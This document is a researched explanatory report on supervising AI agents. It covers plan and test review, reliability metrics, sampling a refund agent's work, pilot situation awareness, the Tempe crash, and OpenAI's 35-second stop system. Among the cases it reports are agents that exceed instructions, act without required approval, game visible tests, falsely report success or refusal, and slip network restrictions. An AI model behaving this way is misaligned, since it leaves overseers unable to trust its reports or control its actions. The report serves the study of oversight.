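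**A supervisor can review the agent's plan instead of its work.** One developer said they looked at the plan and did not care what the agent did in between. This saves a lot of reading, but it works only if the agent follows the plan. In 38% of the failures that Tang and colleagues recorded, the agent violated the developer's explicit instructions. In one case, a developer wanted a minimal database change to allow empty values in a single column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow. A supervisor who had read only a plan for the one-column change would not have known about the rest. The problem gets worse in longer runs. One of the 17 developers had learned that an agent could make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one elsewhere in the project.

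Test results are much quicker to read than code. One developer argued that nobody would need to look at the code if the tests captured everything the designer wanted, but tests rarely do. An agent that can see the tests can also work towards passing them. The blog post *The Check Becomes the Spec* describes an experiment with two commercial agents, 18 runs and a hidden set of 222 tests. The agents scored almost perfectly on the tests they could see, but the product the user had asked for was broken or missing. Anyone who checked only the visible results would have accepted the work. When an agent writes its own tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into both the code and the tests.

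Developers skimmed summaries, function names and the agent's explanations. One compared the agent's changes with its stated reasons and was satisfied when they matched. This check can reveal inconsistencies, but it can miss an error when the explanation contains the same mistake as the change. Tang and colleagues found inaccurate reports by the agent in 23% of failures, including claims that uploads, tests or deployments had succeeded when the next exchange showed they had not. Someone who skimmed such a report could think the job was finished. The errors that worry experienced users most are also hard to spot at a glance. In a survey of 21 such users for *Hedwig* (2026), 13 said they were concerned about subtle bugs that pass review, more than named any other problem.

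**Some developers trust the agent in unfamiliar territory.** One who had never used a software library said they usually had to trust the model about it. Another had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that it looked legitimate. The feature worked, but reading code is a weaker check for somebody who doesn't know what a mistake would look like. Tang and colleagues describe agents that relied on outdated knowledge and refused to use AI models that were available. The developers objected because they knew the models were available. A newcomer would have had good reason to believe the agent and abandon a workable approach.

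This knowledge seems to help when a session runs into trouble. In the study of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic found that users who seemed new to the task reached a verified success in 4% of troubled sessions, compared with 15% for experts. The comparison adjusts for task type, estimated value and whether the user worked in software. However, Claude judged expertise partly by whether users corrected the agent or the agent corrected them, so the measure includes some of the skill it is meant to explain.

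One of the 17 developers gave two different agents the same prompt and trusted the answer more when they agreed. This helps if the agents make different mistakes, but if both learned the same outdated fact, they can agree on a wrong answer and the developer will trust it more.

### Longer runs

The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Agents have since taken on longer jobs. More recently, Park and colleagues observed developers and studied 102 Reddit discussions from May to August 2026, in which some developers said that careful planning let their agents run for days without interruption.

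Developers still wrote little about live monitoring. In the 30 discussions that the researchers coded first, 73 of 1,114 relevant passages concerned monitoring and 74 concerned waiting, compared with 366 on review and 204 on planning. These counts reflect what people wrote about, which may differ from how they spent their time, but they suggest that longer runs have not simply left developers monitoring full time.

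Many developers had instead automated part of the monitoring. Some used one agent to detect when another was stuck, or had agents from different companies review each other's code. Others ran automatic tests after every edit to show the agent its mistakes before it built on them. Developers also turned repeated corrections into standing instructions for later runs. A person might then look only at what remained after several rounds of automated review. Park and colleagues did not measure whether these arrangements caught more errors, and people who post about their methods may be more likely to describe the ones that worked.

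Mistakes in more independent work can also spread further. Tang and colleagues compared agents inside code editors with agents run from a command line. Developers tend to give command-line agents broader tasks. Among failures that caused damage, the damage went beyond the code or the immediate task in 41% of command-line cases and 16% of editor cases, reaching, for example, the project's shared history or a live website. The two groups used different agents for different work, so the command line itself may not be the cause. Even so, reviewing the finished code would be too late to stop an agent from publishing a page while it worked.

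There is still little field data on unattended runs. Baumann and colleagues found that the median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted at least 55 minutes. Anthropic excluded non-interactive use from its study of 400,000 sessions, although it says such use is a substantial share of activity.

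## How to judge an agent's reliability over many runs

To decide whether an agent can pay the next thousand refunds unattended, a shop needs to know how often the agent fails, in which cases, and how much harm a failure does. A supervisor can't learn this by checking that one refund went to the right account in the right amount, because the agent may handle the same request differently next time.

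### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) looked for measures of reliability in aviation, nuclear power and other fields where a failure can kill people. Their paper, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

**Consistency** is whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task under the same conditions. If p is the share of runs that succeed on a task, the outcome consistency for that task is (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Consistency also includes whether the agent takes similar actions in a similar order and uses similar amounts of time and money.

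**Robustness** is how well the agent performs when conditions change. The score is the success rate under the changed conditions divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. The changes include rephrased requests, tools that time out and databases that return dates in a new format. If the refund agent normally succeeds on 80% of requests but only on 72% when customers word them differently, its robustness to wording is 0.9.

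**Predictability** is whether anyone can tell in advance which runs will fail. After each run, the researchers ask the agent how confident it is that it succeeded. To measure calibration, they sort the N runs into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's confidence with its success rate. If group b contains n_b runs, then:

calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |success rate of group b − average confidence of group b|

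Suppose the agent reports 90% confidence in 800 of 1,000 refunds, and 75% of those are right. It reports 60% confidence in the other 200, and 60% of those are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0, and the first applies to 80% of the refunds, so the agent's calibration is 1 − 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.88.

A supervisor can't decide which refunds to check from good calibration alone. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every refund is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings are the same for successes and failures. The researchers therefore also measure discrimination, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. An agent that assigns its confidence ratings at random scores 0.5.

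**Safety** combines how often the agent breaks a rule, such as refunding more than the customer paid, with how bad the violation is. A language model reads each trace and grades violations as low, medium or high, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. If a run contains several violations, only the worst one counts. Two formulas follow:

harm score = 1 − average weight among runs with a violation

safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation × their average weight)

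Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score, but leave safety out because an average would hide rare, severe failures. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends against any combined score. That seems sensible, because a supervisor would respond differently to an agent that struggles with unusual wording than to one that overpays.

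### Two agents that succeed 80% of the time

The shop might try two refund agents that each handle 80% of requests correctly. The steady agent always fails on the same fifth of requests, those where the customer paid partly with a gift card, and always succeeds on the rest. Its success rate on each request is either 1 or 0, so its outcome consistency is 1. The erratic agent has an 80% chance of success on every request, so its outcome consistency is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

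Both agents get 2,000 of the month's 10,000 requests wrong. The steady agent fails only on gift-card requests, so the supervisor can send all 2,000 of those to a person, which takes 200 hours at six minutes each. If the supervisor spends the same 200 hours checking 2,000 of the erratic agent's refunds, they will find about 400 failures and miss about 1,600. Finding every failure would mean checking all 10,000, which takes 1,000 hours.

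This advantage depends on somebody noticing what the failures have in common. Until then, the steady agent is as hard to supervise as the erratic one, and it will keep treating gift-card customers badly. The erratic agent's one advantage is that repeating its work helps. If it worked out each refund five times without paying, and the shop used the majority answer, that answer would be right about 94% of the time, assuming the attempts were independent. Repetition wouldn't correct the steady agent's errors, because it would give the same wrong answer each time.

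It also takes many runs to tell the two agents apart, because some of the erratic agent's tasks will look consistent by chance. With K runs per task, the erratic agent's expected score is 0.36 + 0.64/K, or about 0.49 with five runs. Published figures may also not be comparable, because the formula has changed. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the original version gave every task with mixed results a score of zero, so older scores for outcome consistency are too low.

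### How errors build up over a run

An agent can fail on a fifth of its runs even if it rarely gets any single step wrong. If a run has N necessary steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, the run succeeds with probability p^N. A refund takes about 20 steps, so an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete about 82% of refunds (0.99²⁰). To complete 99% of them, it would have to get 99.95% of its steps right. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that at 99% per step, the success rate falls below one half at 69 steps.

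In practice, the steps are not independent. The same paper cites a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Hard tasks may explain some of that drop, because an agent is more likely to fail repeatedly on them. An agent can also build on its own mistake. If the refund agent opens the wrong customer's order, its later steps may all be correct for that order and still produce a wrong refund. But an agent that notices its mistake can correct it, so one wrong step doesn't always ruin the run.

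Some agents do worse on long tasks than the formula predicts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) analysed 23,392 runs by ten models. One model, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. If its errors were independent, it would have succeeded on 0.758⁴, or 33%, of tasks about four times as long, but it succeeded on 22.2%. Average success across the ten models fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, then rose slightly to 52.1% on very long ones.

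Researchers have also tried to describe the decline with a half-life. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) suggested that an agent's risk of failure might be constant for each minute the task would take a person. In that case, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord has since concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on.

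*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that comparing tasks of different lengths cannot show how an agent's risk of failure changes during a task. Suppose the agent has a constant 10% chance of failing at each step on hard tasks and a constant 1% chance on easy ones. The longest runs will mostly be on easy tasks, so the average risk among surviving runs will fall even though no run becomes safer. To measure how risk changes, researchers need to repeat the same task many times.

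The shop should test long cases separately. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) fitted curves to 10,664 runs and found that the success rate fell by a roughly constant proportion per step in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. The other eight showed a threshold pattern, in which strong models stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length and then dropped sharply. An agent that handles single-item refunds well could therefore still fail on an order with fifteen items.

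### What repeated runs have found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning through several steps. The second, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service, including refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Each model attempted every task five times under normal conditions, and further runs tested robustness.

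Accuracy improved much more than reliability. On Princeton's tracker, which averages the two benchmarks, success rates range from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. This contrast is partly due to how reliability is scored. The model with the 16.7% success rate still scored 0.69, because an agent can fail consistently and because robustness measures only how much its performance drops when conditions change. The separate scores are more informative, with predictability ranging from 0.43 to 0.84 and consistency from 0.69 to 0.84.

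GPT-5.5 comes close to the 80% example. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a success rate of 79.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.829, much nearer to the steady agent than the erratic one. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 also reports overall consistency, which includes the model's actions and use of resources. That score was 0.84 on τ-bench but only 0.61 on GAIA's open-ended questions. Because consistency varies with the task, a shop has to measure it on its own refunds.

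A bad agent can also have a high consistency score. In Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the model, a small one from 2024, succeeded on only 20.5% of runs but had an outcome consistency of 0.761 because it mostly failed the same tasks each time.

Safety scores also need careful reading, because they combine how often violations occur with how severe they are. GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 on τ-bench, even though 6.4% of its runs involved violations. Their average severity weight was 0.6, between medium and high. At that rate, 640 of the shop's 10,000 monthly requests would involve a violation. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models. A language model judged the runs, so some of the recorded violations may be grading errors.

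Calibration improved in recent models, but discrimination did not improve consistently, and on GAIA some of the newest models were worse at it. Most models handled failing tools and altered data formats well. They differed more in how well they handled rephrased instructions, which is a concern for an agent that takes instructions from thousands of customers.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks in areas such as retail, hotel bookings and insurance, giving each model 20 attempts at each task. They reset the database before every attempt and graded the final records, so an agent failed if it changed the wrong order or made an extra change. Claude Opus 5, the best model on single attempts, succeeded 66.5% of the time but completed 47.5% of the tasks on all 20 attempts.

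Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of single attempts but completed only about half of the tasks in all 20 attempts, a steep drop in reliability, as Li and colleagues note. Its failures were concentrated in the other half of the tasks, on which it succeeded 36% of the time on average. If its chance of success had been 66.5% on every task, it would have completed almost none of them 20 times in a row. Single-attempt success rates can hide large differences in reliability between models. Kimi-K3 was 9 points behind Opus 5 on single attempts, at 57.4%, but 30 points behind on completing all 20, at 17.6%.

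On some types of task, nearly every agent is unreliable. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave 13 agents, including one running GPT-6 Astra, three attempts at each of a set of analytical tasks. On one type of task, 11 of the 13 agents failed at least one attempt at every task. Retrying would not make an agent dependable on such work, so the supervisor would do better to give the work to a person.

The most harmful failures may be harder to reproduce. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) ran nine models on 20 business tasks and compared the database before and after each run to look for irreversible damage. More capable models did damage on fewer tasks, but no model did damage on every run of a task. Claude Opus 4.6 did damage on only one task, in which it had to wait for a committee's approval before making a change. It made the change without approval in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a single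 test run would show no damage 84% of the time, and eight test runs would all be clean about a quarter of the time.

A supervisor of such an agent could learn which type of task is dangerous but could not predict which run will go wrong. The sensible response is to control every task of that type, for example by blocking the change until the committee approves it. The study covered only 20 tasks, so it can't show whether damage is equally unpredictable in other kinds of work.

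### What 300 clean refunds show

Suppose a reviewer checks 300 randomly chosen refunds and finds nothing wrong. The agent may still fail sometimes, because a sample can miss rare failures. If the agent fails on a share p of refunds, and the failures are independent, the probability that n refunds are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound on p, at 95% confidence, is the value that makes this probability 5%:

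(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. With 300 clean refunds, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. At 10,000 requests a month, a 1% failure rate would mean 100 bad refunds. The real number may be far lower, or even zero, but 300 reviews are too few to show that. If the reviewer finds one failure among the 300, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

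To bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000, the shop would need 30,000 clean cases. That is three months of its entire output and, at ten minutes per trace, 5,000 hours of reading. Small tests establish very little. After eight clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 31%. (The exact formula gives this figure, since the rule of three is too rough for so few cases.)

### When 300 reviews are worth fewer

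The rule assumes that the reviewer recognises every failure. If they recognise only a share c, the bound becomes 3/(n × c). A reviewer who catches half the errors would have to check 600 refunds to establish the same bound as a perfect reviewer who checks 300. The testers who approved commands for Anthropic's experiment had a catch rate of 13.6%. At that rate, 300 reviews would give about the same bound as 41 perfect ones. Reading a whole trace is a different task from answering a prompt, so the shop should measure its own reviewers' catch rate, for example with seeded errors.

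An average catch rate can also hide a kind of error that nobody catches. A reviewer might notice every wrong amount but never notice that a damaged-goods photograph came from the internet. If errors are split evenly between these two kinds, the catch rate is 50%, but no number of reviews will reveal the fake photographs.

The rule also assumes that failures are independent. Suppose the shop takes its 300 refunds as 30 batches of ten, each from a single hour. Refunds from the same hour can fail for the same reason, such as a fault in a courier's tracking system, so ten clean refunds from one good hour are weaker evidence than ten from different days. Survey statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent cases as:

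n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the size of each batch and ρ is the correlation between failures in the same batch. With batches of ten and a correlation of 0.5, 300 cases give about as much information as 300/5.5, or about 55, independent cases. The formula is only a rough guide when failures are rare.

When a shop repeats the same test request ten times, the results can have a correlation of about 0.5. Khurdi cites a correlation of 0.48 between the scores of repeated runs in another benchmark, ClawsBench. In his own experiment, the correlation was 0.21 for whether a run did damage, so the 300 cases would give about as much information as 100 independent ones. A shop that wants broad evidence should therefore test many different requests, even though it needs repeated runs to measure consistency.

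If the shop samples at random from the whole month, clustering is much less of a problem for estimating that month's failure rate. Clustering can still make the estimate a poor guide to the next month, which may bring a courier fault or a new kind of fraud that wasn't in the sample.

The evidence also loses value when the agent changes. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim applies only to the exact system tested. If the shop changes the model, the instructions, the tools or the documents the agent consults, it has to retest the affected parts. If it rewrites the refund instructions after 200 of its 300 reviews, perhaps only the last 100 still count.

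| Situation | Independent cases that 300 clean reviews are worth | Upper bound on failure rate | Possible bad refunds a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures, perfect reviewer | 300 | 1% | 100 |
| Reviewer catches half the errors | 150 | 2% | 200 |
| Instructions change after 200 reviews | 100 | 3% | 300 |
| Batches of ten with correlation 0.5 | 55 | 5.5% | 550 |

Upgrading to a better model can make an agent less reliable at a particular job. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter then it kept acting* compared GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.5 on 711 business tasks. Both versions of GPT-5.6 scored lower than GPT-5.5 at the same effort setting, by 3.7 to 8.7 points, although both beat it on most public benchmarks. On the tasks that GPT-5.5 completed reliably but GPT-5.6 consistently failed, two-thirds of the failures involved an unnecessary action or a wrong value in the database.

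Some of what a supervisor has learned about an agent remains useful after its model is upgraded. In Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, tasks that the old model always failed remained failures for the new one 93% to 99% of the time. Toloka sells data and testing services for AI, so it has an interest in finding such problems. Its results suggest that a supervisor should keep the list of the agent's known blind spots and look for new ones, but stop relying on the old success rate.

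### A sampling plan for the refund agent

Before it counts failures, the shop has to decide what a failure is. Paying the wrong amount or the wrong account is one. Wrongly refusing an honest customer is another, so the sample should come from all requests, not just the ones the agent paid. The shop might also count a correct refund if the agent skipped the identity check, because the same shortcut could later let a fraudster through.

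A reasonable plan for 10,000 requests a month would combine three kinds of checks:

| Check | Requests | Human hours |
|---|---|---|
| A program compares every refund with the order and payment records | 10,000 | None |
| A person checks every refund above $200 before payment | 500 | 17 |
| A person reads the full trace of a random sample of the rest | 300 of 9,500 | 50 |

The total is about 67 hours a month, compared with 556 hours for approving every action. The program can find refunds that exceed the purchase price, go to a new account or pay the same claim twice. It should check the payment records instead of the agent's closing message. Li and colleagues found that many failed runs ended normally after valid-looking changes, and in one of the model families Khurdi tested, the agent made a forbidden change while saying it had refused.

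The plan covers all 500 large refunds because each one can cost a lot and there are few enough to check. Smaller refunds are limited to $200 each. If the 300 sampled requests are clean, the 1% bound allows about 95 bad refunds among the other 9,500, which would cost at most $19,000. That maximum holds only if the payment system stops the agent from exceeding the limit or splitting one large refund into several small ones.

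Random sampling also helps detect frauds that stay below the limit. Of a thousand false $30 claims, about 32 would appear in the sample. A reviewer might accept any one of them alone but become suspicious after seeing ten with the same wording.

A program should choose the sample, drawing some requests every day. A supervisor who picks the requests may choose short or interesting ones, and an agent that could predict which runs someone will read might handle those differently. Long or unusual requests may need a larger share of the sample because they are rarer and agents tend to fail more on long tasks. The supervisor would then have to weight the results to estimate the overall failure rate.

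*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends setting minimum acceptable results before the runs begin, so that the shop can't explain away a bad month. For example, after two failures in a month's sample, the shop could require the agent to get approval for all refunds until someone has fixed the cause. This rule would take effect in about 80% of months if the agent's true failure rate were 1%, and in about 4% if it were 0.1%. If the reviewer caught only half the errors, however, the rule would take effect in only 44% of months at the 1% failure rate.

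A single failure is also a reason to search the agent's other runs for the same mistake. Toloka found that when a model passed a task on some attempts and failed it on others, the failed attempts usually all missed the same field in the same way. If a reviewer finds that the agent forgot to subtract a gift-card payment, the shop can check every recent refund for that mistake instead of waiting for it to appear in the next sample.

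After changing the model or the instructions, the shop should rerun a fixed set of past requests in a test environment, including those the old version got wrong. It could then check 300 live refunds in the first week instead of over a month. This would establish a 1% bound for the new version sooner, but it takes 50 hours that week.

The plan will never show that the agent fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests. That would take 30,000 reviews, or more than eight years at 300 a month, and the shop would replace the model many times before then.

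### Rare catastrophes

Averages can hide the failures that matter most. If a shop handles 10,000 refund requests a month, an agent that overpays by $10 on 1% of them costs it about $1,000 a month, and a sample of 300 would usually reveal the problem. A second agent pays every refund correctly, except that once in a million requests it refunds every order in the database, at a cost of $5 million. That agent costs $50,000 a month on average, but its record would be perfect until the first disaster, which would take about eight years to happen.

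This is a sound objection to any single reliability score, and it is why Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately. But a separate safety score doesn't solve the problem, because a failure that never appears in the tests cannot lower that score. They note that the aviation industry aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this from flights alone would take 3 billion hours without a catastrophic failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. The industry instead classifies possible failures by how bad they would be, and requires more rigorous development of systems whose failure could be catastrophic.

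The shop can do something similar by working out what the worst possible run would do and making that impossible. The agent does not need permission to refund every order. A daily limit of, say, $20,000 on all refunds would stop the $5 million disaster whether its probability was one in a million or one in a thousand. The payment system has to enforce that limit, and the shop can test it by trying to exceed it.

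Sampling also provides little evidence about deliberate attacks. Natural errors may occur at a similar rate from month to month, but a fraudster who finds a request that fools the agent will send it again, and the failure rate could rise from almost zero to 10% in one afternoon. Even a year of clean samples would be poor evidence that an untried attack would fail. Rabanser and colleagues leave attacks out of their measurements.

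The monthly sample can also miss smaller groups of harmful refunds. If 20 of the 9,500 smaller refunds go to fraudsters' accounts, there is a 53% chance that the sample includes none of them. The automatic comparison with the payment records would catch any that went to a different account from the one the customer paid from. It would miss a fraudster who had taken over the customer's account and then made a claim that looked normal.

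Even when the sample includes a bad refund, the shop has usually paid it by the time somebody reads the trace. The review can improve later refunds, but recovering this one depends on whether the payment is reversible. Holding refunds for a day before paying them gives the supervisor some time to stop a bad one, if something draws their attention to it.

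## Noticing trouble and stepping in while there is time

Holding refunds for a day helps only if somebody notices a problem, works out what it is and cancels the payments within that day. Research on pilots and other operators of automated systems suggests that these steps are harder for people who have only been watching.

### Situation awareness

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of a situation while it is still changing. The engineer Mica Endsley divides it into three levels: perceiving what is happening, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next.

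Suppose a courier's tracking system fails, so that parcels in transit appear to be missing, and the refund agent starts reimbursing customers. A supervisor who sees that refunds have tripled since nine o'clock has perceived the change. They comprehend it if they realise that the agent is mistaking an outage for lost parcels. Projection means expecting the agent to keep issuing refunds until tracking returns, by which time many customers will have both their parcel and their money.

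People can perceive something without comprehending it. The same supervisor might see the figure and attribute it to the week after Christmas. Slides by SA Technologies, Endsley's company, give the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed on its approach to Strasbourg in 1992, possibly because the crew entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees. The cockpit panel displayed the two settings with almost the same digits, so a pilot could read the number correctly and still misunderstand what the aircraft was about to do.

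### The out-of-the-loop problem

People who only watch an automated system tend to be slower to detect a fault and take over than people who have been doing the work themselves. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Possible causes include the decline in attention during long monitoring (the vigilance decrement), complacency, fading skills and the loss of feedback from doing the task by hand.

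In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested how much control a person needs to keep. Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules to recommend a choice. In the five versions of the task, they decided alone, received recommendations, approved the system's choice before it took effect, could veto its choice, or left everything to it. The expert system then failed, and participants had to decide for themselves.

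After the failure, people who had left everything to the system took longer to decide than those who had worked by hand. Slower decisions went together with lower situation awareness, which fell less among people who had kept some control. Participants still perceived the information in front of them, but they understood less well what it meant for their task. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from working actively on a problem to passively receiving answers. If people had stopped looking, their perception should have suffered too.

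Telling supervisors to pay attention may therefore not solve the problem. A supervisor could read every line of the refund agent's trace and still be slow to see why the refunds were wrong, because they had not worked through any of the cases themselves.

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber report a later experiment in which 30 people worked on a simulated control task with different parts automated. Performance improved most when the computer carried out the actions, but people then recovered worse when the automation failed. When the computer chose between options, people had a lower workload and better situation awareness. So automation does not always reduce awareness, and its effects depend on which part of the work the person keeps.

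Both experiments were laboratory simulations, and in the 1995 study the participants lost the expert system's help completely. An agent in trouble usually keeps producing work that looks plausible. Its supervisor has to discover the failure first, so the delay in practice could well be longer.

### Five seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car running the company's own automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes on a route it had already completed once that evening.

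The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the operator. The timeline below follows the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Smart Cities Dive reports when the car recognised the emergency, and IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports the one-second delay in braking.

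| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down towards her phone |
| 5.6 to 1.2 | Tracks her, reclassifies her several times and fails to predict her path | Looking down towards her phone |
| 1.2 | Recognises an imminent collision and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down towards her phone |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up at the road |
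| 0.02 | Travelling at about 39 mph | Starts to steer left |

The operator braked only after the impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, overseeing its operators ineffectively and doing too little about complacency. Five months before the crash, according to Streetsblog USA, Uber had gone from two operators in each car to one.

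The operator needed to see Herzberg about three seconds before impact to stop in time, assuming she took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked at 7 metres per second squared. At 45 mph, or about 20 metres per second, the car would cover 30 metres before the brakes engaged and another 29 before it stopped. Without braking, it would cover those 59 metres in about three seconds, so an operator who looked up with one second left could not have stopped in time. Braking too late to stop would still have reduced the speed of the collision.

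The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, but she might not have had the full 5.6 seconds. Visual Expert's *Death By Uber Part 2* quotes the investigators as saying that even an attentive driver might not have seen Herzberg when the car did, because drivers on a curve don't usually scan outside their lane.

The car's software tracked an object for 4.4 seconds and kept reclassifying it, which was a sign of trouble, but the operator got no alert in that time. Uber had also switched off the collision warning and automatic braking that Volvo had built into the car. Uber had added the one-second suppression to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms, because a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a crash. But the design relied on a person to handle the emergencies that the software had been slow to recognise.

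Better software would have helped more than a quicker operator. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators its revised system would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

The Tempe crash is weaker evidence about people who watch attentively, because the operator was looking at her phone and didn't perceive the danger. Participants in the 1995 experiment perceived the information but had trouble understanding it. A supervisor of AI agents can fail in either way.

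### The time budget of an intervention

An intervention works only if a signal of trouble appears, a person notices and understands it, and that person has the authority and the means to act before the harm is done. The operator in Tempe had the authority throughout, and she had a steering wheel and a brake pedal. But she lacked an early signal, and she was not looking at the road.

As with the steps of a run, small risks of failure add up: five independent links that are each 90% reliable make a chain that works only 59% of the time. Even when every link works, their combined time has to fit within the time available:

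t_signal + t_notice + t_understand + t_authority + t_stop < t_harm

Time is measured from the moment something goes wrong. The first term is the wait until a signal appears, and the last term on the left is the time the stop takes to work after someone orders it. The right side is the time until the harm is done.

With a refund agent, harm usually accumulates instead of arriving all at once. If the agent makes r bad refunds a minute, the number it pays before the stop is r multiplied by the sum on the left. Suppose that during the courier's outage the agent pays 10 bad refunds a minute, and that 11 minutes pass between the alert and the stop:

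| What happens after the alert | Minutes | Bad refunds paid meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor notices the alert | 4 | 40 |
| They work out that the tracking data is wrong | 4 | 40 |
| They reach the manager who can suspend refunds | 2 | 20 |
| The payment system stops accepting refunds | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 11 | 110 |

At $30 each, the 110 refunds cost $3,300. That total excludes refunds issued before the alert. If a program compares refunds with the usual level only every half hour, the outage could go undetected for up to 30 minutes and add as many as 300 refunds. Checking every five minutes would save far more money than a faster stop button.

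The shop could also let the supervisor pause refunds before investigating, without asking anybody. The pause would then come five minutes after the alert instead of 11, and the agent would pay 50 bad refunds instead of 110. This makes sense when a pause does little harm. A mistaken ten-minute pause in refunds delays some customers slightly, whereas a car that brakes hard on a false alarm may injure somebody.

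Slowing the agent down is another option. Spread evenly over a 30-day month, 10,000 requests come to about one every four minutes. A limit of one refund a minute would allow four times the normal volume and reduce the damage in those 11 minutes from 110 refunds to 11. Customers would wait longer at busy times.

The 11-minute figure also holds only if someone is there to see the alert. If it arrives at 11 p.m. and the supervisor reads it at 7 a.m., the agent has time to pay 4,800 bad refunds. A daily limit of $20,000 would stop it after about 670 refunds, or 67 minutes. The limit works even if no one notices or understands the problem, but once reached, it also blocks every legitimate refund until someone lifts it.

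Holding payments for a day gives the supervisor more time to step in, because the harm is done only when the money leaves. All 110 refunds would then still be in the queue when the supervisor pauses the agent. The supervisor also has to freeze the queue, since stopping the agent doesn't cancel payments it has already ordered.

### A stop within 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a system for stopping AI agents quickly. The company's researchers run many separate jobs in which models work as agents. The central system, called Control Room, can end a job's model output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. OpenAI built it after several incidents, including one in July 2026, in which its agents got around restrictions on their internet access.

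*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how Control Room stops a job. Each job sends its identification number with every request to a model, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once somebody orders a stop, Control Room refuses the job's further requests. The stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests. If Control Room breaks down, every job loses access to models.

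This design works even if the agent and the code around it don't cooperate, which is a clear advantage over asking the agent to stop. But it cuts off only the model, and CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the rest of the job may keep running. For example, a program the agent had already started could go on deleting files.

The 35 seconds start when the instruction arrives, so they exclude the time before it, which can be much longer. On 20 September, an agent in training was trying to identify the author of a blog post and reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its network restrictions. A monitor raised an alert about 15 minutes later, and a person began reviewing it three minutes after that, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. The run continued for about two and a half hours.

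NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the automatic stop had not worked as expected, which caused confusion about whether the run should have stopped at all. Control Room would have helped with the first problem, but not with a reviewer's uncertainty about whether to order a stop. Two and a half hours is more than 250 times as long as 35 seconds.

Mediafax describes another case of misunderstood alerts. When agents failed to find the information they were looking for, the system misclassified some alerts as failed attempts to get out, even though the agents had sent requests to outside services.

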